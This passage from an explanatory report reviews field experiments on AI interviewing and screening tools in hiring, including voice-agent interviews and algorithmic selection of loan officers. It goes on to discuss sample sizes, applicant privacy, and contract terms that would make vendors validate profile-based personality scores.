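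That argument depends on knowing that the correlation is positive. If it is as low as 0.05, establishing this takes thousands of hires. The screen also has to beat other cheap options. In the insurer's example, a conscientiousness questionnaire with a correlation of 0.20 would gain about $3,500 per hire, four times as much as the weak score.

One advantage of random selection over a weak score is that an applicant who is rejected once has the same chance as anyone else the next time. An applicant with a sparse LinkedIn profile may get a low score from every employer that uses the software. If the score barely predicts performance, those employers gain little from repeatedly rejecting the same person.

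An employer that uses a screen could let a small random sample of low scorers through to the next stage. Tracking how the ones it hires perform would give it some evidence about the people it normally rejects. Without that sample, it might treat rejected applicants as failures when it retrains the software, an error that *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* warns against.

### Field experiments that followed hires

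A correlation shows whether high scorers perform better, but not whether a company hires better people after adopting the software, since recruiters may ignore the scores and applicants may drop out. To find out, researchers can randomly assign applicants to different hiring processes. Several have done so, though none of the experiments below tested personality scores from online profiles.

The largest of these studies is Jabarian and Henkel's *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), which covered 70,884 applications for entry-level customer-service jobs in the Philippines. The researchers worked with PSG Global Solutions, a firm that recruits for other companies. They randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters reviewed each interview and the applicant's results on a language and reasoning test,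 then made the hiring decision.

Recruiters offered jobs to 9.73% of applicants in the AI group and 8.70% in the human group, a relative increase of 12%. Applicants in the AI group were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to stay for at least a month. Most of that difference came from the extra offers, since the number who stayed a month was about 4% or 5% higher per offer.

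The experiment tested whether AI or humans should conduct interviews when humans make the hiring decisions. The AI interviews covered more topics on average, which may have given recruiters better information. The AI didn't score anyone's personality or choose whom to hire, so the results are not evidence for software that does either. One-month retention is also a limited measure of success, although the firm itself uses it.

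Jabarian and Henkel (2026) report in a revised version of the paper that hired workers' productivity did not decline. According to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, only some of the hires had performance records, and these showed no meaningful differences. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* quotes Jabarian as cautioning that current technology is probably best suited to structured jobs with many applicants.

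*Better Together* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing AI assessments. In its first experiment, 1,108 applicants for technical jobs completed an AI interview. Some recruiters saw a report with the AI's ratings of each applicant's skills, while others saw only the résumé and a résumé score. A hiring manager then interviewed the shortlisted applicants without knowing which recruiters had seen the reports. The manager passed 46% of those chosen with the reports and 29% of those chosen without them.

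The difference of 17.5 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from about 1 to 34. A second experiment, with 34,493 applications, found a difference of 20 points, but its interval includes zero. The reports therefore seem to help recruiters find people whom a hiring manager will like. Aka and colleagues say they have no data on retention or productivity after hiring. About 75% of invited applicants never finished the AI interview, and an employer should count that loss when it judges the process.

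In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) randomised over 3,000 applicants for US technology jobs to different interview formats. Professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool both scored 1,019 of the recorded interviews, and the researchers checked the applicants' LinkedIn profiles a year later. Applicants whose AI score was one standard deviation higher were about 7 percentage points more likely to have a new job or role, compared with 4 points for the recruiters' scores. These figures correspond to correlations of about 0.14 and 0.08.

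The study randomized the interview format but not the scores, so this part is an ordinary prediction study. It suggests that AI scores predict who will find work at least as well as recruiters' scores. For getting a new job, the AI scores' advantage was significant only at the 10% level. Avery and colleagues found no difference in prediction by gender or ethnicity. But getting a job depends on impressing other employers, and people who interview well tend to do that whether or not they are good at the work.

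Only one of these experiments let an algorithm choose employees and then measured how they performed. In *Behavioral Measures Improve AI Hiring*, Dargnies, Hakimov and Kübler (2025) studied loan officers at a microfinance company and trained an algorithm to predict which employees would earn a bonus in their first year. *Improving AI Hiring*, a summary on the research centre's blog, reports that the algorithm was right for 65.1% of people when it used demographic data and 69.7% when it also used questionnaire answers about traits such as patience and attitude to risk.

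The researchers then compared people hired by the algorithm with people hired by managers. The algorithm's hires did marginally better, but they were significantly more likely to earn the bonus only among people still employed when the company decided on bonuses. Counting only those people weakens the result, because the two methods may have led different kinds of people to leave. The study shows that a company can test an algorithm this way, but it used people's answers to questions, so it can't show how the same method would work with LinkedIn profiles.

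The registered trial *AI Integration in Hiring* (Ali, 2026), now under way, is designed to randomly assign 1,304 applicants to AI-assisted or human screening of their CVs, and to AI training or no training. At 3, 6 and 12 months, managers will review the performance of those hired. The trial can reliably detect only differences of at least 0.40 standard deviations in its main outcomes, which are test, résumé and interview results. The performance reviews will cover far fewer people, so a null result on performance would not rule out a meaningful difference.

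An experiment on profile scores would need a similar design, with the insurer assigned at random to hire the top tenth on the score or use its usual method. If the usual method were no better than random, detecting the benefit of a score would take about 90 hires in each group for a correlation of 0.24 and about 2,040 in each for a correlation of 0.05. Both numbers would be higher if the usual method were better than random.

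### Privacy, data access and incentives

The study requires the insurer to keep data on people it rejects, and to record characteristics such as ethnicity for the test of equal prediction. The insurer could ask applicants for separate permission to do this and promise that their answer won't affect their application. An outside researcher could then use matching codes to link the vendor's scores to the insurer's performance data, so that neither company sees both. People who refuse may differ from those who agree, so the researcher should report how many refused.

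Replacing names with codes protects scores better than profiles, because a detailed career history can identify someone without a name. Deleting the profiles would protect applicants but make it impossible to rescore them after the scoring tool is updated. A reasonable compromise is to keep profiles only from applicants who consent, store them on the researcher's own system, and set a fixed date for deleting them.

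Vendors often have no access to performance records, but some recruitment platforms do. J-PAL's *Combining AI and Human Judgement to Improve Labor Market Matching* describes a planned five-month pilot in Mexico that uses the platform Apli's access to employee performance data. The results will help the researchers decide how large a later trial must be. Insurers that hesitate to run a study with thousands of hires could also start with a pilot.

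Jabarian and Henkel's arrangement with PSG is another useful model. The firm supplied the data under a written agreement but had no role in the analysis or the decision to publish. After the study ended, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the firm and renewed the research partnership, as he and Henkel disclose. Access to company data can create continuing ties like these. They don't undermine a registered experiment, but they are a reason to have other researchers repeat the work.

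Vendors' incentives are harder to fix. A vendor that pays for a large study may learn that its product doesn't work, while a competitor that never checks can keep selling. Employers have a similar problem, since a poor result could embarrass them or help a rejected applicant who sues.

Buyers could change this by making the study a condition of the contract. The vendor would supply a frozen version, an independent researcher would register and run the analysis, and both companies would agree in advance to let the researcher publish the results, whatever they were. A group of insurers could share the cost and hold back part of the vendor's fee until the results are public. A vendor confident in its scores would have little reason to refuse, especially if the insurers agreed to buy the product once it passed.
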